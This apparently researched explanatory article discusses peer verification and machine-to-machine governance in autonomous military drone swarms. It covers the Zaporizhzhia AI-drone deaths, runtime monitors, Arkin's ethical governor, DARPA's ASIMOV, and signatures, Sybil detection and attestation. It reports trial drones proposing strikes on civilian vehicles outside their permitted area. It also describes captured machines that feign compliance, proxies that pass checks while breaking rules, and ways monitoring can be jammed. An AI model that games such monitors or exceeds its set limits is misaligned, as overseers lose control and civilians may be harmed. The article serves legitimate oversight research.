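# Peer verification and machine-to-machine governance in networks of autonomous military systems

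## Autonomous military networks and why machines might have to check each other

In peer verification, machines in a network check whether another machine in the network keeps to the limits that people have set for it. Machine-to-machine governance is the wider set of rules on membership, authority and sanctions that machines apply to each other without a human deciding each case. For example, a drone performs peer verification when it detects that another drone in its network has flown into a forbidden area. If it then stops relaying that drone's messages, it is applying a rule of machine-to-machine governance.

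Neither peer verification nor machine-to-machine governance is established military practice. Most of the evidence comes from swarm robotics, computer security and runtime monitoring (in which a program compares a system's events with a written rule while the system operates), and very little comes from fielded weapons. Whether machines might have to check each other has become a practical question because armed drones now fly in groups, and some fly with no working link to an operator.

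### Platforms, swarms and the place of the human

A platform is one uncrewed vehicle or weapon in such a network, with its own sensors and computer. A swarm is a group of platforms that coordinate among themselves, without an operator steering each one. Six drones that take off together but never exchange a message are strictly a salvo, although news reports use "swarm" more loosely.

The disputed functions of an autonomous drone are selecting a target and attacking it, while plenty of its other automation, such as holding altitude or finding the way home, is uncontroversial. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, take as typical the US definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets after activation with no further action by an operator. Weapons that an operator watches and can override count too. Lundgren and Wood object that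 the definition is too broad to be of much use in debate because it also covers landmines and anti-radiation missiles, which are decades old. They say the same of the wording that a United Nations expert group agreed in 2026, which adds that the engagement must be capable of causing loss of life, a condition that debris from an intercepted missile can also meet.

The human's role matters more for a group of platforms. A person "in the loop" must approve each target before the machine attacks it. A person "on the loop" supervises and can veto an attack, but the machine goes ahead unless stopped. A person "out of the loop" sets the task before launch and has no further say. A veto is a weaker safeguard than it looks because it depends on the communications link. If the link drops, a rule that requires approval stops the attack, but a rule that only permits a veto lets it proceed, because the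 machine receives no veto whether the operator consents or is jammed.

Officials do not always use these labels strictly. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of an article by Katrina Manson, covers Swarm Forge, a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms. A defence official said the humans in its trials were "on the loop", but then explained that a commander confirms the choice of target, which means a person decides each attack.

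When reading claims about autonomous strikes, it helps to distinguish between "last mile targeting", weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and swarms, as *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) does. In last mile targeting, a weapon with limited autonomy or a lost link completes an attack, as when a drone steers itself into a tank that an operator has marked.

### What takes the human out

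Jamming prevents human oversight most directly. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion piece that calls for a treaty on such weapons, describes missions behind enemy lines in which electronic jamming shuts out the pilot completely and nobody can verify what the drones saw or targeted, even after the strike. If this is right, the only equipment able to record what a drone did may be the drone itself and the other drones around it.

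Speed is the second reason, though for swarms the argument still rests mostly on arithmetic. In 2026 the drone software company Auterion demonstrated how five small quadcopters cover the last 200 metres to a tank by themselves. At an assumed 20 metres per second, that takes ten seconds, so a person reviewing the five attacks separately would have two seconds for each. Two hostile swarms reacting to each other would leave even less time and could escalate without anyone ordering it. But slow human reaction was not the deciding factor in the reported killings described below.

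Until now, according to Breaking Defense (2026), each drone has needed at least one trained operator, who directs it constantly by remote control in all but the most basic tasks. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a single competition. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, an official memorandum from the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, puts the combined output of US adversaries at millions of unmanned systems a year. Needing one pilot per drone limits the size of any attack, even though these drones are cheap and expendable and only a fraction of the 60,000 would ever fly at once. Armed forces want to remove that limit.

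### What armed forces field and test

The main US effort to let one operator command many vehicles is a software project called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit opened a $100 million prize challenge for it on 13 January 2026 (DIU, 2026). The software is meant to turn a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into actions by the vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, whose Defense Autonomous Warfare Group is a partner in the project, wanted commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, and said the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme, which lets one operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed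 Drone Fleets* (2026). It will publish the results when the challenge ends. Neither announcement specifies how many vehicles one operator would control or mentions vehicles that check each other.

The organisations that would use such software are new as well. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo came two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. The Army is also setting up an autonomous systems command, according to *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026). In the Army's August trials at Fort Bragg, which included drone swarms, a counter-drone turret still needed a human to authorise its fire. A more basic obstacle is that platforms can hardly hold a vote without a common message format. *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused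 on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army asked defence companies to hack into each other's autonomous systems so that the machines could communicate at all.

Ukraine has far more combat experience. Fink and Westlake (2026), who count themselves among the developers of such systems, write in *NATO Drones* that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions there since April 2024, many of them under electronic warfare. That figure counts missions the software supported, not swarm attacks. In the model they describe, the software works out which drone is best placed to continue. One operator supervises several linked drones, confirms the target and makes the final decision. Fink and Westlake concede that there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence once communications begin to fail. An operator in that position would also be poorly placed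 to confirm a target.

Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, claims that the company's technology has been used in 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them with software that helps identify the target. InternetUA reports that these drones flew singly and that a spokesman for the Ukrainian armed forces could not comment. Meier says that a human commander still checks every target before a strike, though the technology no longer requires it. Auterion's swarm flights took place in the United States. In a five-drone demonstration on a Maryland farm, the operator chose which parts of a tank's hull to target by picking five patches of pixels on the lead drone's picture, and pressed a button. Each drone then held to its own patch. Auterion has also destroyed three inflatable tanks in Florida with a coordinated group of drones carrying live explosives, and has controlled two swarms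 of 11 drones each.

*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a trial in which a Swedish drone did this with the help of a map that people had drawn. In the June round of Swarm Forge, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacks on white civilian Chevrolet pickups outside the operational area that the organisers had set. The official who described the episode thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert. The human commanders rejected the proposals, and nothing in the account suggests that anything else would have stopped the drones.

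### Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think no person picked the final target. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers worth a few hundred dollars each. The one whose data they read was unencrypted, so they could view its terrain images and the code for the kinds of target it was meant to recognise. They believe an operator programs a drone to fly to a specific place, such as a gas station, and the drone picks out an object there, such as a propane tank, as it approaches.

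So a human chose the site and the software chose the object, which the drone never reached. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, so the immediate fault was in navigation. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The evidence is good by the standards of this subject, but most of it comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage that the newspaper's reporters photographed was from other drones in the attacks.

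The earlier case is less well documented. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that in 2024 ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. People had selected the area, and AI identified the targets inside it. The source is the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), a German news report, also presents the trial as an arms producer's claim. If the claim is true, the software had more latitude near Bakhmut than in Zaporizhzhia, because people had chosen only an area, not a particular site.

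Both cases remain exceptions. Meduza notes that until now the two armies have used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. The six drones in the Zaporizhzhia group were not a swarm by the definition above, and they also illustrate a problem with relying on drones to police each other. A drone that never transmits is hard to detect and has no control link to jam, but it cannot report a neighbour or receive a warning about one.

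### Who does the checking

A constraint is a limit that humans set on what a platform or the whole swarm may do, such as a forbidden zone or a required authorisation. Three kinds of checker could monitor compliance with it.

The platform can check itself, for instance by comparing its position with a stored map before it moves. This requires few resources and no communications link, but the computer running the check may itself be faulty or under enemy control.

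A central station can check every platform using the reports it receives. It has a view of the whole group, and a human can work alongside it. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes a commercial orchestrator that enforces fleet-level constraints on timing, priorities, mission phases and operational authorities while a human operator supervises. This approach depends on the link to the station, and an enemy who takes over the station controls the whole fleet.

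Peers can do some of the checking when the station is out of reach. Neighbouring drones may still be in radio contact after jamming has cut the longer link to the operator, and a neighbour has its own sensors, so it need not rely on what the suspect reports. But the neighbour may itself be the captured machine, and its accusation false. Even uncompromised neighbours may make the same mistake as the suspect if they run the same software. Another drone with the same training might well have approved the white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial as targets. A peer that only compared the pickups' coordinates with the boundary of the operational area would have caught the error without needing to recognise the vehicles.

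None of the public accounts of the weapons and trials above describes a platform that checks whether another platform obeys its constraints. The drones share positions and divide up tasks, but a human or central software performs the compliance checks that the accounts mention. This is weak evidence that peer checks don't exist, because, as Wood and colleagues point out, states may classify much of a military system's design or publish only part of it. Without public examples, any claim about how well peer verification would work in a weapon is an inference from other machines.

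### Ten drones and three constraints

Suppose ten armed drones are on a mission and out of contact with their operator. Their commander has given them three constraints. No drone may enter a forbidden zone around a hospital. No drone may attack without a valid human authorisation that covers the target and the time. The ten together may send at most 60 radio messages in any minute, because transmissions help an enemy locate the group.

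The enemy may have captured up to three of the drones. Capture includes altering a drone's software before launch or breaking in by radio during the flight. A captured drone is a Byzantine machine, which in computer science means one that may behave in any way, including sending false information, because of a fault or hostile control. It may obey every rule for an hour and then attack, or report an uncompromised neighbour for something that never happened. The other drones run their proper programs but have no record of which machines, if any, the enemy controls.

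Some constraints are easier to check than others. A neighbour within range can measure a drone's position and compare it with the zone, but it cannot tell whether an attack was authorised, because authorised and unauthorised attacks look the same from outside. The limit of 60 messages a minute applies to the whole group, so if each of the ten drones sends seven, which may seem modest for a single drone, the total of 70 breaks the limit. Checking uses the same allowance. One round in which all ten drones broadcast an assessment of a suspect uses ten of the 60 messages, so a group that checks its members too often will either break the limit or have few messages left for the mission.

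## Turning orders and legal limits into conditions a machine can check

A machine can check an order only after someone has rewritten it as a condition on data that the machine has. For example, "Keep away from the hospital" does not specify a distance, so it might be rewritten as "The drone's position must never lie within 500 metres of this point." The commander's staff have to make choices like this before launch, and those choices determine what the drones will later treat as a violation.

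### Three orders in temporal logic

A runtime monitor reads a timed trace, which lists moments and the facts that held at each. A trace might record that at second 0 drone 4 received authorisation to attack target A, and that at second 95 it attacked. Temporal logic expresses rules about traces by adding operators for time to ordinary logic, in which ¬ means "not" and → means "if ..., then ...". The operator G ("globally") means that something holds now and at every later moment. ONCE[0,600] means that something held at least once in the past 600 seconds. *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy rules among cooperating software agents, uses ONCE to require one event before another.

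The order to stay out of the forbidden zone is the simplest of the three in the ten-drone example. For every drone d, at every moment, d is not in the zone:

G ¬inZone(d)

The order on attacks refers to the past. Whenever drone d attacks target x, a human must have authorised d to attack x within, say, the previous ten minutes:

G (attack(d, x) → ONCE[0,600] authorised(d, x))

Small differences in a condition's wording can change what it permits. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic to check whether pilots follow controllers' instructions. One of its patterns forbids an action until it is authorised, but sets no time limit after that. Under this pattern, a drone with a single authorisation could attack the same target all day. The ten-minute version still needs further conditions to prevent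 a second attack on the same authorisation, or an attack after a commander withdraws permission five minutes in.

The limit on radio messages is a sum. If sent(d) is the number of messages that drone d has transmitted in the past 60 seconds, the rule is:

G (sent(1) + sent(2) + ... + sent(10) ≤ 60)

The count must always cover the previous 60 seconds, not each minute by the clock. Otherwise the group could send 60 messages in the last ten seconds of one minute and 60 more in the first ten seconds of the next without the breach being detected. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes MonPoly, a monitoring program that can check rules of this kind, such as a limit of five unusually large withdrawals per user in 31 days.

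### What a monitor can decide

A monitor has data only on what has happened so far, which limits the rules it can decide. One entry into the zone is enough to establish permanently that a drone has broken the first rule. But a drone that has stayed out so far could still enter later in the flight, so the monitor can report only that it has found no violation yet.

Suppose the commander also orders each drone to report every attack to the operator eventually. A monitor can never confirm that a drone has broken this rule, because the drone may still report, or that it has followed the rule, because it may fail to report the next attack. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, use a rule of this form as their example of one that no monitor can decide. If the drone must instead report within five minutes, the monitor can detect a violation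 when that time passes without a report.

Amara and colleagues also prove a general test for a widely used timed logic. A monitor can detect every violation of a rule if, when the rule is written with "not", "and" and "until", every "until" without a time limit stands under an odd number of negations. "Never enter the zone" becomes "not (the flight continues until the drone enters the zone)", which passes because its only "until" stands under one negation. The reporting rule becomes "not (the flight continues until there is an attack after which not (the flight continues until a report))", which fails because the second "until" stands under two negations. Adding a deadline for the report makes the rule pass, because the test ignores any "until" that has a time limit.

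Errors may be more likely in the facts a monitor receives than in its logic. Luvini and colleagues' monitor logic gave the expected verdict in all 1,495 of their synthetic situations. The complete system, which also had to transcribe radio speech and match it to surveillance data, reached an F1 score of 0.85 on real traffic. A score of 1 would mean that it found every violation the human annotators had marked and raised no false alarms. Drones exchange digital messages, so they do not need to transcribe speech, but they must still turn noisy sensor readings into facts such as inZone(d). With a position error of 20 metres, a drone flying 10 metres outside the boundary could appear to be inside it. Whoever writes the rule must therefore also decide how much uncertainty to tolerate.

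Two air accidents that Luvini and colleagues reconstructed show that a rule must also specify what a permission covers and which instruction takes priority. In 2006 the crew of Comair flight 5191, whom a controller had cleared to taxi to runway 22, took off from the shorter runway 26, and 49 of the 50 people on board died. Checking only that the crew had some clearance would have missed the error. For the same reason, the drones' rule specifies the target x in both halves, so that permission to attack A does not cover B. At Überlingen in 2002, where 71 people died, a collision-avoidance system instructed a crew to climb while the controller's standing instruction was to descend. International procedures give the onboard system priority once its advisory is active. Orders to a swarm can conflict in the same way, so someone has to write down in advance which one prevails.

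### Which rules a peer can check

| Constraint | The platform itself | A peer with a sensor in view | Someone with data from the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the forbidden zone | Can judge | Can judge | Can judge |
| No attack without authorisation | Can judge before firing | Can judge only with a copy of the authorisation | Can judge if the data include authorisations |
| At most 60 messages in any minute | Can count only its own | Can count only those it receives | Can judge |

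A platform can also test an action before carrying it out, while a peer can usually test it only once the action is visible. This delay matters less for the forbidden zone, because a neighbour can see a drone heading for the boundary.

The commander can make the rule on attacks easier for peers to check by requiring every drone to broadcast its authorisation before it attacks. A neighbour that detects an attack without having received a copy then has some evidence of a violation. The evidence is imperfect because jamming may have blocked the message. Each broadcast also uses up one of the 60 messages, and the neighbour needs a way to tell a genuine authorisation from a forged one. One question on a risk checklist from the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, is whether a system's lethal functions can be made to activate only after a "verifiable transmission" from an accountable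 authority. Researchers at the school propose rewriting such questions as "shall" statements in procurement contracts, so that testers can measure compliance.

Rules for a group can look like rules for one machine. In a civilian example, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom. No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, which any robot can check for itself. At most one may be in the amber zone around it, so two robots can break the rule together. A single peer that can see the whole amber zone could check this. The last rule is that fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery area. In a swarm of five, one stationary robot is already 20%, so the rule amounts to an individual ban. In a swarm of 50, four robots may stand still, so judging whether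 a stationary robot is part of a violation requires data on the others. How machines could pool such data is a separate problem from writing the rule.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Commanders can phrase orders to suit machines, but states wrote the law of armed conflict for people. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) concludes that using an autonomous weapon is unlawful if its user cannot limit its effects as the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions require. States and experts disagree on whether the law regulates only the effects of attacks or also requires humans to make certain judgements. If it requires human judgement, even a perfect formula would not satisfy the law on its own.

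The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Autonomous weapons work from target profiles, which are patterns that sensors can recognise, such as the outline of a tank. A profile may match the legal rule closely for a tank in open country, but it matches much less closely for people. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that whether an act counts as direct participation depends partly on whether its purpose is to support one side against the other. A camera can record a man loading crates onto a truck, but his purpose may not be visible.

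Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A drone can estimate the blast radius and count the people it detects inside it. But the military advantage depends on the commander's plan, which may have changed since the drone lost contact, and no sensor measures whether a number of deaths is "excessive". *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) similarly argues that this weighing depends on the situation and will usually involve some human control.

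Precautions include verifying the target, choosing weapons that reduce civilian harm and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be protected. Much of this is procedural, so a monitor could check whether a drone took a second image from another angle or turned away after detecting a civilian. But the law requires all feasible precautions, and deciding what was feasible takes judgement. A monitor can therefore establish that a drone skipped a required step, but not that it took enough precautions.

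### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led a well-known early attempt to build such limits into a weapon. His group demonstrated the ethical governor in simulation in 2009. It is a software component between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out, and it handles each proposal in six steps:

1. It turns sensor and mission data into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted area".
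2. It retrieves the active constraints. Those from the laws of war apply to every mission, and changing them takes special two-key permission. Those from the rules of engagement, which set out when a force may fight, can differ between missions.
3. It tests the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any of them applies.
4. It tests the obligations. Unless at least one of them requires force against this target, the attack remains blocked.
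5. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point with the least expected damage. If the damage is still too high for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon.
6. It permits or suppresses the attack. If it suppresses one, it reports the constraint responsible, so that the robot or a human commander can make a new plan.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. That decision required only the target's identity and location. In another simulation, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. This result depended on a table of hypothetical values that set the acceptable damage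 for each of five levels of military necessity.

The design also assumes that the drone can accurately tell combatants from civilians, which is the hardest part of distinction. The governor checks only the machine it runs on, so an enemy who controls that machine's software could switch the governor off. A peer could repeat the cemetery test from its own observations, but to repeat the convoy decision it would need the same table and the same estimate of the convoy's importance.

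### ASIMOV

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has since tried to measure compliance instead of building it into a weapon. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (DARPA, 2024), a call for proposals, proposed a 24-month effort to score how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready an autonomous weapon is for it. The call limited the work to doctrine, humanitarian law, rules of engagement and ethical standards "that can be enumerated". DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

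One of the contracts, worth $3.9 million, went to a team led by the software company Kitware (2024). Members of that team have published the clearest results so far. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, broke five Pentagon principles for responsible AI down into 135 observables, each of which a simulated drone either passes or fails. One requires the drone to detect a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show the vehicle. They ran a target-search drone through 215 simulated configurations. The drone classified people and vehicles well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy conditions, and they conclude that it should not operate where bystanders are likely.

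A drone's score can rise when it fails an observable, because the score is the lowest difficulty among the observables it passed. In a worked example with three observables, a drone passes all of them and scores 30 with full confidence. In a second run it fails the easiest one and scores 50, but its confidence drops to 66%. Someone who looked only at the score would prefer the run with the failure.

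Arkin now works on the same problem with Lockheed Martin, another of the seven contractors. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues accept that nobody can prove directly that a weapon "acts ethically", so they divide this claim into smaller ones until each rests on something observable. In their scheme, a score of 0 means a proposed use is illegal, and 1 means minimal legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it. They reuse the convoy scenario from 2009 but report no test results.

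### When the proxy replaces the rule

All these methods check a measurable proxy for the rule, and a machine can satisfy the proxy while breaking the rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) deliberately includes such loopholes. In one, a script confirms that a safety log exists but not that its data are authentic. Similarly, a check that a drone took a second image of its target would pass even if the image showed only smoke.

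The problem gets worse when a system combines several proxies into one number. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, assume that someone has found acceptable measures of ethical qualities, and ask only how to weight them. They compare two hypothetical scenarios for an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 on protecting its own forces and 4 on proportionality, and the second scores 8 and 10. With weights of 0.54 for force protection and 0.46 for proportionality, the first scenario wins by 9.94 to 8.92. With weights of 0.07 and 0.93, which take an expert's expectations into account, the second wins by 9.86 to 4.77, although the weapon's conduct in each scenario is unchanged.

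Akay and colleagues weight each measure by how much it varies, and they accept that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario. This makes some sense for choosing between options, since a quantity that is the same for every option doesn't help distinguish them. But it would be a perverse way to judge proportionality, because an attack does not become more acceptable when all the alternatives are equally deadly.

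A narrow proxy can still bar clear violations, provided that nobody treats passing it as permission. Staying out of the zone around the hospital does not make a drone's attack proportionate, but it does prevent an attack from directly overhead. But the rule would also stop a drone from entering the zone to intercept a missile heading for the hospital. Still, for a group out of contact, a few blunt prohibitions on place, time and authorisation are a better basis for peer verification than a shared estimate of proportionality. Two uncompromised drones with good sensors should usually agree on whether a neighbour has broken one of these prohibitions.

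Rules can also go out of date while the drones are in the air. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes machine-readable legal instruments, including military mission plans, that software would check against the law in force at the time of each act. The paper lists drafting as one limit of the design and empirical validation as an open question. A swarm without a communications link also could not receive amendments.

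### Why tests before launch are not enough

Even a swarm that passes thorough tests may need checks in flight, because the number of situations to test grows very quickly with the number of robots. Each cloakroom robot in the model of Abeywickrama and colleagues is in one of six states, such as searching or dropping off, so ten robots have about 60 million possible combinations. The model reduces this to 3,003 by counting how many robots are in each state, but it then no longer identifies which robot did what. Amara and colleagues point out that a runtime monitor avoids this problem because it follows only the sequence of events that actually occurs.

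Combat will also produce situations that no tester listed. Akram, Markantonakis and colleagues (2017) argued in *Security, Privacy and Safety Evaluation of Dynamic and Static Fleets of Drones* that policies fixed before a mission suit predictable surroundings, and proposed that drones in unpredictable ones learn and decide together in flight. Earlier tests would then be an even less reliable guide to how the drones will behave.

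Some constraints are set only when a mission is assigned, so a laboratory cannot test for them in advance. It can test whether a drone respects forbidden zones in general, but not whether it has permission to attack a particular bridge tonight. *ARC* (2026) makes this criticism of a Google DeepMind safety benchmark for robots called ASIMOV, which is separate from the DARPA programme of the same name. The benchmark measures how AI models behave under test conditions but does not establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

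Monitoring cannot replace testing. Diller and colleagues found the failure near bystanders in a simulation, where nobody could be killed, whereas a peer might have discovered it only after an attack. But they acknowledge that simulation cannot measure how well a drone physically resists enemy tampering. A test result also applies only to the software the testers examined, and a captured drone may be running something else.

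## Proving which machine is speaking and what software it runs

Before a drone acts on a radio message from another drone, it needs evidence of which machine sent the message and whether that machine still runs its approved software. This evidence matters most when the message is an accusation, a signed report that another machine has misbehaved. Digital signatures can identify the sender, and a technique called attestation can provide evidence about the software. Engineers developed most of the methods below for sensors, factory equipment and laboratory robots, so applying them to armed drones is an extrapolation.

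### Keys and signatures

A digital signature uses two matching keys, one secret and one public. The sender computes the signature from the message and its secret key, which it never transmits, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Before a mission, the operator gives each drone its own secret key and a certificate, a statement signed by the operator that a particular public key belongs to that drone. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) uses this arrangement for swarms of small devices and adds a second certificate for each device's approved software.

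Signatures also let peers check whether a drone is obeying the rule against unauthorised attacks. If the commander signs each authorisation, any drone with the commander's public key can tell a genuine one from a forgery. The signed text has to name the drone, the target and the time limit, or a captured drone could reuse a real authorisation for a different attack.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a faster alternative to a signature, and uses one secret key shared by the sender and receiver. On the slower of the two processors that Asokan and colleagues considered, a signature would take an estimated 57 seconds and a MAC takes 48 milliseconds. But any machine that can check a MAC can also produce one. If all ten drones and the commander shared a key, an enemy who extracted it from one drone could forge the commander's authorisations and messages from every other drone. Drones with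 modern computers have little reason to accept that risk, because they can produce signatures quickly. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 23 milliseconds for one common type of signature on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

Separate keys limit the damage from a capture. An enemy with drone 4's secret key can send false positions and accusations as drone 4 from any transmitter, and the messages will pass every check by the other drones. But the enemy cannot sign as drone 5 or as the commander. Protected hardware makes a key harder to copy, though malware on the drone may be able to make the hardware sign a false report.

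Malware can reach military drones by routes as ordinary as a removable drive. In 2011, a virus that recorded pilots' keystrokes spread this way to the Predator and Reaper systems at Creech Air Force Base, bypassing the separation between classified and public networks, according to Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025) in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*. Many civilian drones are even less protected. US rules require small drones to broadcast their identity and position, and Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, call this system "highly unsecured".

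### One attacker posing as many machines

In a Sybil attack, one machine invents many identities to gain influence in a network. If a group decided by majority vote, an attacker with eleven invented members could outvote ten real drones. Certificates prevent this because the attacker cannot sign new ones, so three captured drones provide only three identities. But a central authority must issue the certificates. *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) argues that keys are hard to manage when robots often join and leave, and cites John Douceur's proof that Sybil attacks are always possible in practice without a central authority.

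Their alternative relies on all the false identities transmitting from the same place. A quadrotor spins on the spot while its two Wi-Fi antennas record the signal from each sender. Software combines the recordings to imitate a large directional antenna and works out how much power arrived from each direction, including reflections from walls. If this power profile is nearly the same for several supposed robots, they probably share one transmitter. The system gives each sender a confidence score between 0 and 1 and treats any sender scoring below 0.5 as a false identity.

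Gil and colleagues tested this with quadrotors and ten ground robots in a room about 10 by 8 metres. The system detected 96.3% of the false identities from a stationary attacker and wrongly flagged 3% of genuine robots. False alarms rose to 6.1% when the attacker moved. When the attacker changed its transmission power for each identity, the system caught every false one, while a simpler method based on signal strength caught 74% and wrongly flagged 27% of genuine robots. In a delivery test, a quadrotor that visited every reported customer would have flown about 42 metres on average, but with the detector it flew 12, close to the ideal of 11.

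The open sky is a harder setting because it has few reflections to distinguish one sender from another. In a chamber that absorbs reflections, a genuine robot directly in line with the attacker received a low score, and the system could separate the two only when they were about three degrees apart. If that figure held outdoors, two drones a kilometre away would have to be at least 50 metres apart across the receiver's line of sight. Gil and colleagues also assumed that each attacker has a single antenna. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust in Resilient Distributed State* (2020) points out that radio noise makes any such guarantee probabilistic. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019) objects that such methods need bulky multi-antenna equipment, and proposes fixing small reflecting tags to each robot instead.

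Certificates are the stronger defence for a military group whose membership is fixed before launch. The radio method could help when a drone has to deal with machines that carry no certificate it can check. The method cannot show whether the one real machine behind a signal is under enemy control.

### Attesting one machine

Attestation is cryptographic evidence from a machine about which software it is running. Suppose drone 5 wants to check drone 4:

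1. Before the mission, the operator computes a hash of drone 4's approved software and gives it to the other drones. A hash is a short value that, for practical purposes, changes whenever any part of the software changes.
2. Drone 5 sends a challenge containing a new random number.
3. Protected code on drone 4 computes the hash of the software now in memory.
4. The same code signs this hash together with the random number and sends the reply.
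5. Drone 5 checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hash with the expected value.

The random number stops malware from storing a good reply and sending it again later. Without the protected code, malware could skip the measurement and return the expected hash. In one of the hardware designs that Asokan and colleagues used, the protected code is in read-only memory, and a guard circuit makes the signing key available only while the processor is running this code.

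Larger devices can use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. Software can only extend the chip's measurement registers, which replaces the old value with a hash of that value and the new measurement. Malware therefore cannot easily restore an earlier reading. Hsu and colleagues put the price at $0.20 to $0.80 per chip in bulk. Attestation took 529 milliseconds on their Raspberry Pi, mostly because the TPM is slow.

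Attestation is especially useful against a captured drone that obeys every rule for an hour and then attacks. Its neighbours see no misconduct during that hour, but if the enemy has altered the stored software, a single check could reveal the change.

### Attesting a whole swarm

If each of the ten drones challenged the other nine separately, they would send 90 challenges and 90 replies, three times their limit of 60 messages a minute. SEDA reduces the traffic by arranging the devices in a tree. A verifier, such as a ground station, challenges any one device, which becomes the root. The root challenges its neighbours, they challenge theirs, and so on until every device has a parent.

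The replies travel back up the tree. Each device checks its children's software against their certificates, counts how many devices below it took part and how many passed, and sends both totals to its parent. The root signs the final totals. With ten drones, the verifier accepts the swarm only if the root's own software is correct and both totals are nine. The exchange takes about 30 messages, including a closing message to each drone, if the drones transmit only along the tree.

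Asokan and colleagues simulated networks of up to a million devices. In tree-shaped networks, a complete check took less than 25 seconds on the slower processor and less than two on the faster one. They estimated that each device would use less than 60 millijoules, which is negligible for any aircraft. The simulations assumed that every device stayed connected and kept the same neighbours throughout the check.

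Drones in combat may not stay in range of one another during a check. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, notes that the tree SEDA uses to collect results is not fault tolerant. If a drone near the root moves out of range during a check, the results from every drone below it are lost. SEDA counts devices that do not answer as compromised, so an enemy could make several uncompromised drones fail the check by jamming one. Asokan and colleagues suggest routing replies around broken links, though this requires more messages.

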